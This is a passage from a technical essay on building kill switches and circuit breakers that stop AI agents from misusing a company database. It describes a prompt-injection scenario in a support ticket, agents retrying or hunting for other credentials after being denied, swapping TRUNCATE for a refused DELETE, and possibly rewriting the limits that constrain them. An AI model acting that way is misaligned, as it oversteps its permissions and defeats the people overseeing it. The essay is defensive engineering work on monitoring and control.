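A long rollback can burden the database. If the `UPDATE` would take 20 seconds to close two million tickets and the breaker stops it after 15, the database may have 1.5 million changes to undo. Agents that need those tickets wait until the rollback finishes. SQL Server reports the rollback's progress. In Microsoft's sample report, a rollback is 80 percent complete with ten seconds left, or 50 seconds in total at a steady speed. PostgreSQL avoids most of this wait because it keeps the old version of each row. It can abandon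 the new versions almost at once, but they take up space until a cleanup process removes them.

A rollback can also get stuck. Microsoft has fixed a fault in SQL Server that left some killed sessions rolling back indefinitely. It arose when an administrator had set up the server to record transactions and filter them by query text, as somebody might do when building a kill switch.

Structural changes are the hardest to undo. MySQL commits a `DROP TABLE` automatically, and before running it, also commits any changes already made in the transaction. An agent could update two million tickets inside a transaction, then create or drop an unrelated table, and the update would become permanent. A program that counts changed rows before the commit would have no chance to roll back, so it should refuse structural commands from the agent. Some structural changes are slow enough to stop partway. When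 MySQL alters a table by making a copy, a kill aborts the operation and deletes the copy.

The agent keeps any rows it received before the cancellation, and a few more may arrive afterward because they were already on the network or waiting in the proxy.

### Reconnections, retries and other credentials

A harmful query can start again after its session ends. Riggs, Ciolli and colleagues (2019) point out in *PostgreSQL 11 Administration Cookbook* that a client may silently reconnect after losing its connection, depending on how its developers wrote it. Connection pools do this routinely because they are meant to keep sessions available.

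In *KILL CONNECTION or KILL ends the Session/Connection but not the Running Query*, Dubey describes starting a MySQL query that would wait 600 seconds, then killing its session from another window. The same query then appeared in a different session. The output shows that the command-line client had lost its connection and made a new one, but Dubey concluded that `KILL` had failed to stop the query. A member of MySQL's verification team said the client resends the query after a disconnection, and called this potentially dangerous for statements that modify tables. In the same test on MariaDB, the query did not reappear.

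If that query had been the `UPDATE` that closes every ticket, the database would have undone the changes and then begun making them again. A breaker that kills each new session could repeat this cycle many times. `KILL QUERY` avoids the automatic reconnection because the connection stays open.

The agent may still retry, as the attacker in the extortion case did, or search for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. A plain "permission denied" can start the same kind of search. The query tool should instead tell the agent that its access has ended and it must stop the task. The agent may ignore this message, so the breaker must also stop the agent's program and block its other routes.

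Those routes include database passwords in settings files, cloud credentials, and any roles the agent created while it had access. The company's record of each agent's credentials covers only those the company issued, but searching the audit log for commands that create roles or grant permissions can reveal others.

A transaction that spans several databases may also remain unresolved after its session ends and continue to hold locks. SQL Server lists these transactions under session number −2, and an administrator can end them with a separate form of `KILL`. PostgreSQL has a similar kind, called a prepared transaction, that `transaction_timeout` doesn't apply to.

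### The order of the steps

The order matters because the agent keeps working while the breaker acts. If the breaker ends the agent's sessions before it disables the login, the pool can open a new session in between. The following order closes that gap:

1. Refuse the agent's new queries at the inline check and cancel the one that is running.
2. Save the session's details, including the query text, its start time and the client's address.
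3. Disable the role's login and revoke the agent's other credentials, including those for the cloud.
4. End every session under the role and confirm that they have closed.
5. Pause the agent's program, save its memory and pending actions, and then stop it.
6. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, and set its unfinished tasks aside.
7. Try to log in with the old credentials and check that the database refuses.

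In PostgreSQL, steps 3 and 4 might begin with these commands:

```
ALTER ROLE support_agent_07 NOLOGIN;

SELECT pid, pg_terminate_backend(pid, 5000)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'support_agent_07';
```

The second command finds all the role's sessions and waits up to five seconds for each to end. MariaDB has a shorter form because its *KILL* accepts a user name in place of a session number.

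For agents in its cloud, AWS instead recommends saving the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations first, then blocking the credentials, and finally notifying dependent systems. This protects evidence that would disappear with the agent, and it works well for slow faults. In a fast leak, however, another 50,000 rows would escape during the ten seconds it takes to copy the agent's memory. Cancelling the query first prevents most of that loss and destroys little evidence, because it ends neither the session nor the agent's program.

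AWS also warns against stopping an agent's program without revoking its credentials, because somebody can restart it with the same identity and permissions. Many companies restart stopped programs automatically, which could bring the agent back within seconds.

AWS suggests sending unfinished tasks along a safe fallback path. If the ticketing system gives ticket 48213 straight to copy 08, and the ticket contains a planted instruction, copy 08 may trip the kill switch too. Passing the ticket along like this could disable all twenty copies one after another, so a person should read it before another copy gets it.

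### The breaker's three states

For each agent, a circuit breaker is closed, open or half-open. The names come from electrical circuits, in which a closed switch lets current flow. When the breaker is closed, queries run normally. When it is open, it refuses all queries. When it is half-open, it allows queries within tight limits for a trial period.

```
when agent A sends query Q:
    if state[A] is OPEN:
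        refuse Q
    else if Q passes the trip point,
         or state[A] is HALF_OPEN and Q exceeds the trial limits:
        state[A] = OPEN
        refuse Q
        carry out the seven steps
    else:
        run Q

when reviewers approve A's return:
    trial[A] = 20
    state[A] = HALF_OPEN

when A completes a ticket and state[A] is HALF_OPEN:
    trial[A] = trial[A] - 1
    if trial[A] is 0:
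        state[A] = CLOSED
```

This is an inline breaker. If the evidence appears only when rows start to return, the breaker cancels the query instead of refusing it.

In the original pattern, a timer moves the breaker from open to half-open, because a broken payment service usually recovers by itself. A timer also makes sense when the problem is database overload, since the surge in queries may have passed. It makes less sense when an agent is following a planted instruction or has a bad prompt, because the cause will still be there when the timer ends. In those cases the breaker should stay open until somebody has removed the cause. AWS recommends that several people authorise the agent's return, which helps prevent a hurried one.

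The breaker also has to store its states where they survive a restart. If it keeps them only in memory, a crash resets every agent to closed. A company with two proxies needs a shared record, because an agent that one proxy blocks may otherwise get through the other.

### A session from first query to limited return

Suppose copy 07 of the support agent has its own role and connects through a proxy. The proxy tracks which ticket the agent is working on and limits each query to ten rows. Ticket 48213 contains a planted instruction to collect passwords from other complaints.

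| Time | What happens | State | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads ticket 48213 | Closed | The query runs |
| 10:00:20 | It reads ticket 48214 | Closed | The proxy records the query |
| 10:00:25 | It reads tickets 48215 to 48219 | Closed | The proxy sends an alert and slows the agent |
| 10:00:40 | It requests tickets 48220 to 48319 | Open | The proxy passes on ten rows, and the eleventh trips the breaker |
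| 10:00:41 | The pool tries to open a new session | Open | PostgreSQL refuses the login |
| 10:00:45 | The agent repeats its request | Open | The query tool replies that access has ended |
| 10:00:50 | The breaker saves the agent's memory | Open | The breaker stops the program |
| 10:15 | An engineer finds the instruction | Open | Staff take over the ticket |
| 10:20 | The agent returns with a new credential | Half-open | The proxy allows one row per query, from assigned tickets only |
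| 11:00 | The agent completes its twentieth ticket | Closed | The usual limits apply |

The agent received one, then five, then ten tickets that it didn't need, 16 in total. A monitor that read the log and took two seconds to respond would have let through all 100 rows of the last query, because the database sends them in 20 milliseconds. The total would then have been 106 tickets, and the next request might have been larger.

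The breaker could have tripped at 10:00:20, when the agent first left its task, but customers sometimes mention an earlier ticket, and exposing one ticket does little harm.

At 10:20 the agent starts with an empty memory. The engineer uses the saved memory only for the investigation, because restoring it would also restore the planted instruction.

### When a trip interrupts legitimate work

Suppose the breaker trips by mistake and ends an agent's session while the agent is closing a ticket. If the agent put the status change and the history line in one transaction, the database rolls back both, so the ticket stays open and another worker can start again. If the agent committed each statement separately, the ticket may be closed with no history line to explain why.

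The worst time for the kill switch to trip is just after the agent sends `COMMIT`. If the connection ends before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the change took effect. If it repeats the work, it might add a second history line or, on a billing system, issue a second refund. To make repeating the work safe, the company can give each task a unique number and have the database reject a second entry with the same number.

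A rollback undoes only database changes. If the agent told the customer by email that the ticket was closed and then lost its session before the commit, the message is wrong and no one can withdraw it. The agent's program should send such messages only after the database confirms the commit. The breaker can also list the agent's unfinished tasks for staff, who then check for messages and payments that don't match the records.

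False trips waste more work when a job is long. A nightly job that updates two million rows in one transaction loses everything if the breaker trips after 50 minutes, and the database may need many more minutes to undo the changes. Splitting the job into batches of 1,000 rows limits the loss to one batch, and the job can resume where it stopped. But each batch becomes permanent when it commits, so if the job is faulty, a true trip can save only the rows the job hasn't reached. Small batches are therefore better for a tested job that runs every night, but one transaction is safer when an agent is making a large change for the first time, because the company can still undo the whole change.

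## Acting before a person can respond

The breaker can carry out these steps within seconds, but only if somebody has authorised it to act alone. If a person has to approve every stop, an agent can finish copying a table before that person responds. But if the breaker may stop anything that looks suspicious, one outdated profile could shut down the whole support desk.

### Dividing authority in advance

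A company can divide these decisions according to how easily it can undo a mistake. If the breaker wrongly refuses a query, the agent can send it again. If somebody wrongly deletes a credential, every program that used it needs a new one. For the support desk, the division might look like this:

| Action | What it takes to undo a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or refuse one statement | The agent sends it again | The breaker |
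| End a session | The agent reconnects and repeats its open transaction | The breaker |
| Block one copy's login and cloud access | An engineer lifts the block | The breaker, which alerts the engineer |
| Block more than three copies at once | Staff work through a backlog of tickets | The on-call engineer |
| Delete a role or credential | Staff replace it in every program that used it | The on-call engineer |
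| Restore a copy's access | Nothing may undo the harm if the cause remains | Two people |

The breaker can block cloud access with a deny rule, which an engineer can easily remove. Deleting the credential can wait until someone has checked what else depends on it.

People should decide whether to restore the agent's access. The breaker can block the agent again, but the agent may drop a table before that happens.

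The limit of three copies prevents a faulty breaker from shutting down the whole desk. If false trips are rare, four copies are unlikely to trip the breaker at once by coincidence. Either the breaker is wrong or the copies share a bad prompt or model update, and an engineer has to find out which. In the meantime, the breaker should keep refusing dangerous statements from every copy, and it can limit the remaining copies to one row per query from their assigned tickets.

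Some stops are easy to undo in the database but still disrupt work outside it. If an agent confirms bookings for a car rental firm, a 15-minute stop leaves people waiting at the counter. The company should therefore list what depends on each agent before it decides what the breaker may do without a person's approval.

IT Brew asks who gets to shut down agents embedded in a vendor's software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. For a database, the customer doesn't have to settle this first, because whoever runs the database can disable the agent's role without the vendor's help.

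### Holding a statement for approval

If the proxy holds a risky statement, such as a `DELETE`, until a person approves it, the statement can't run before then, however slowly the person responds. But the agent and its customer have to wait.

The wait depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. A reviewer who needs five minutes per statement can handle 12 an hour. If statements arrive at random and review times vary in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from hold to decision is

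**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

where μ is the number of statements the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Statements held per hour | Average wait at 5 minutes a review | Average wait at 1 minute a review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour | 1.2 minutes |
| 12 | Grows without limit | 1.3 minutes |

Eleven held statements an hour is less than half a percent of the support agents' 2,400 queries, so even a very selective rule can overwhelm one reviewer. The last column shows that a reviewer can clear the queue by skimming each statement for a minute. This is tempting because most held statements are harmless, so skimming will usually seem to work.

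The proxy should hold a statement for review before the database runs it. If the proxy lets the `UPDATE` that closes every ticket run and holds only the commit, the transaction keeps two million rows locked during the review. Other agents can read those tickets but can't change them. In PostgreSQL, an uncommitted `DROP TABLE` blocks even reads of the table.

The reviewer needs to know how many rows the statement will change, and the planner's estimate may be wrong. The program that counts changed rows before a commit can run the `UPDATE`, get the true number, roll the statement back and then ask for approval. This locks the rows for perhaps 20 seconds instead of 15 minutes, but the database has to run the statement again if the reviewer approves. The method is safe only for statements whose effects the database can fully undo.

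An approval can also go out of date. For example, a statement that closes all tickets marked as duplicates might match 40 tickets when the agent sends it and 4,000 when the reviewer approves it an hour later, because another agent has marked more. The program should count again before the commit and ask for a new approval if the number has changed much. If nobody answers within a set time, it should refuse the statement.

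### Careless approval

Most evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from coding tools, which often require approval before running a command or changing a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, evidently including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often review prevents harm.

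*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who keep clicking "allow" may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than because they trust the agent. A company that relaxed its rules because reviewers approved 99 percent of requests could therefore be making a serious mistake.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found watching the work more useful than approving each step. That is reasonable for code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but interrupting an agent does not undo a database statement that has already committed.

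*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce approval prompts. If users can choose "always allow", they see fewer prompts but gradually trust the agent with more than they intended. Some tools ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Another method is to screen actions by risk and ask only about the dangerous ones. The comparison found that only this last method was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product had adopted it.

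That finding dates from May 2026, and products have since moved closer to it. By August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described coding agents that combined reusable permission rules with automated review. It also proposes basing the rules on consequences, such as spending, sending, deleting or accessing private information. A support company could then hold every deletion and let ordinary lookups through, but it would still have to decide which lookups are too private to let through.

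The content of the prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. A reviewer who sees only this statement might take the `WHERE` clause as a sign that it is safe:

`UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id > 0;`

A better prompt would describe the effect, the task and the chance of recovery:

```
Sender:   support_agent_07, working on ticket 48213
Effect:   closes 2,000,000 tickets (normally 1)
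Recovery: only from the backup made at 02:00
No reply: the statement is refused after 10 minutes
```

The proxy should build this prompt from the database and the ticketing system, because the agent's own description may be wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent that is denied permission can find another way to do the same thing. If a reviewer refuses a `DELETE`, the agent might try `TRUNCATE`, which also empties the table. For the rest of the task, the proxy should therefore block any query that would have the same effect as the refused one.

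### Kill switches on sale in late 2026

Most kill switches for AI agents on the market in November 2026 left the decision to a person. The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch that month. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the switch can terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* adds that an authorised administrator must trigger the switch and that an audit trail records every action. At launch the switch stopped agents at a gateway, and the ability to stop them on the computers where they run was due soon afterwards.

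| Product | What it can stop | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | The agent's program, its relaunch and its network access | An administrator |
| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | One agent, or its access to tools and data | A user of the product |
| JetStream AI Kill Switch | One agent's access | The customer, on demand |
| Trust3 AI Agent DOS | The agent | A person, or a security score below a set limit |

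Another CrowdStrike product inspects agents' prompts for misuse and can automatically have the agents' access revoked, which the company claims happens "before damage is done". CrowdStrike evidently accepts that software should withdraw permissions by itself, but that an administrator should decide whether to shut the agent down.

JetStream's switch is reversible and affects only the chosen agent. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, which repeats the vendor's claims, says the product links each action to the person who started it, the agent's identity and the employee responsible for that agent. This would help a company with twenty copies of the same agent tell them apart.

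None of these descriptions covers limits on SQL statements or rows. The products stop agents, so a company would still need something that recognises a harmful query. A switch operated by an administrator shortens only the time it takes to stop the agent, which helps little if deciding to use it takes 15 minutes.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a similar objection in comments to Cybernews. He agrees that a kill switch is useful as a brake, but says "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it." He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga has its own security services to sell, but the objection fits the database wipes, where stopping the agent was simple once someone knew it was necessary, and nobody knew in time.

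An automatic trigger like Trust3's solves the timing problem only if the score is reliable. TechRadar doesn't report how often any of these products trips falsely or fails to trip, so a customer would have to measure those rates.

### Stopping less than the whole agent

In *When Guardrails Break*, Carignan (2026) argues that automatic responses are necessary but should be narrow. She works for Darktrace, which sells software of this kind. She concedes that security teams have good reason to hesitate, because a bad response can stop critical work and do more damage than the original incident. She recommends interrupting only the risky behaviour, for example by blocking one connection or one tool call, so that people gain time to investigate while other work continues. Her colleague Kellie Regan adds that the response should be immediate when confidence is high and milder or reversible when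 it is low.

For the support agent, a narrow response would refuse the query for ticket 48214 while the agent continued with ticket 48213. A mistake would then cost one query instead of a session. Neither writer gives test results, however, and the approach has a weakness when the agent keeps trying. If a check catches 87 percent of harmful queries and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

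**1 − 0.87ⁿ**

The chance that at least one query gets through is 13 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for three, 50 percent for five and 75 percent for ten. An agent that rewrites refused queries may succeed more often, because it can learn from each refusal. The breaker should therefore count refusals and end the session after two or three, even if each refusal blocked its query.

Check Point, another security company, distinguishes between an agent that an attacker has taken over and one that pursues its own task too eagerly, according to the Finnish electronics publication ETN. Check Point wants software to stop the hijacked agent immediately. For the overeager agent, which it considers much more common, it proposes "agentic steering", in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks the dangerous ones and suggests a safe alternative. Shutting down an overeager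 agent would abandon useful work, and if that happens too often, people start looking for ways around the controls.

In Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. The result is plausible because an agent given a permitted way to finish its task should be less likely to search for a forbidden one, but the number of attacks and their success rate would make it more convincing.

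Error messages could steer an agent that queries a database. If the support agent requests the whole `tickets` table, the query tool can refuse and tell it to request ticket 48213 by number. The tool should not silently rewrite the query to return ten rows, because a reporting agent might then tell a manager that the company has ten complaints.

Hijacked and eager agents are hard to tell apart at the database, because an agent that reads extra tickets due to a planted instruction sends the same queries as one that misunderstood its task. Carignan takes a more practical view, that intent matters for the investigation but doesn't change the need to stop the damage. The breaker can base its first response on the possible harm. If that harm is small, it can steer the agent once, then stop it if it tries again.

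### A precedent from stock trading

Stock markets faced the same choice earlier, because trading software can also do great damage before a person understands what is happening. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the new orders reactivated, and this function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight's system sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer requests.

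Staff saw unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the tool that displayed them was not connected to the system that sent orders. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse. An automatic limit that stopped the orders first would have let them look for the cause without losing $10 million a minute.

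US rules already required such a limit. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors, such as duplicates or orders of an implausible size. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule. The obvious database equivalent is an inline check with a budget for rows and changed records, operated by someone other than the query's sender.

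The comparison with brokers fails in several ways. A broker can add up its exposure in dollars and set one limit because orders have a price, but database rows have no common value. An agent that reads a single card number may do more harm than one that reads a thousand old tickets. A broker can also sell an unwanted position at a loss, while a company can't take back data that someone has copied. Finally, Knight's loss built up over 45 minutes, so a budget that adds up past activity would have greatly reduced it. The same kind of budget wouldn't stop an agent whose first statement drops a table.

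### Who may change the breaker

An agent with an administrator's password could raise the limits or delete the rule that would stop it. Kamra's joint approval scheme, designed to restrain dishonest administrators, also reduces this risk by giving each administrator a share of a secret signing key.

The shares are points on a curve. In a simplified example with three administrators, any two of whom can sign, the curve is a straight line and the key is its height at zero. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the administrators receive 11, 15 and 19. Any two of these numbers determine the line and therefore the key, but a single number fits any key. If three signatures are required, the line becomes a parabola. In general, when k administrators must sign, administrator i receives

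**sᵢ = (d + a₁i + a₂i² + … + aₖ₋₁iᵏ⁻¹) mod m**

where d is the key, the a's are random numbers and m is a large number that the database derives from two secret primes.

To sign a rule, the database calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the rule's conditions and actions, and each administrator's share of the key produces a partial signature of that hash. The database combines these into an ordinary digital signature, which it can verify with a public key, without anyone reassembling the full key. It discards the full key after handing out the shares, so a dishonest administrator can't find a stored copy.

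If three of five administrators must agree (k = 3), one writes a rule and two others must approve it before it takes effect. Suspending or dropping a rule also takes three administrators. The rule stays in force until its suspension is approved, so one administrator can't switch it off just by starting the procedure.

Kamra also considered ways around the signatures. If an administrator edits an active rule directly, the signature no longer matches. The database also signs the total number of rules so that it can detect deletions. An administrator can't reinsert a dropped rule with its old signature, because the database assigns the rule a new number and the signature covers the old one. An administrator can still block a new rule by submitting an invalid partial signature. Kamra doesn't consider this a major problem because his aim was to protect existing rules.

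Administrators would have to sign a kill switch's profile and trip point as well as its rules, because an agent could change those instead. How the shares are stored also matters more with agents. In Kamra's implementation, the database keeps each share encrypted with a key made from the administrator's password. If one settings file contained three administrators' passwords, an agent that found it could sign anything. Kamra mentions smartcards as an alternative, which would be safer as long as they are not left connected.

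Joint approval is slow in an emergency. If the breaker fails at three in the morning, the on-call engineer may need an hour to reach two colleagues. The company can let one engineer take all the agents offline and send their tickets to staff, while still requiring three people to approve running the agents without the breaker.

### What the law requires

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, is still a bill. On 26 November it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported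 on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which AI proposals should become law. A separate Senate bill, announced in September, proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew.

The House bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, shut them down, and end or suspend users' access. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would therefore apply to a few large AI companies. The bill would not require a business like the support company, which only uses such a model, to monitor its own database.

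The draft does share one idea with a graduated breaker. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk, from slowing a system or disabling one capability to suspending the whole system or switching to a backup. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

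Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that answers ordinary complaints would usually fall outside the category.

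The vendor states in Help Net Security that the Act "now requires" a safe halt. But an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Neither the American bill nor the European law specifies database monitoring or how a company should detect that a stop is necessary. A stop button could also halt an agent's program but leave its last query running in the database. For an agent that changes records, a safe state would presumably also require the database to finish or roll back that query.
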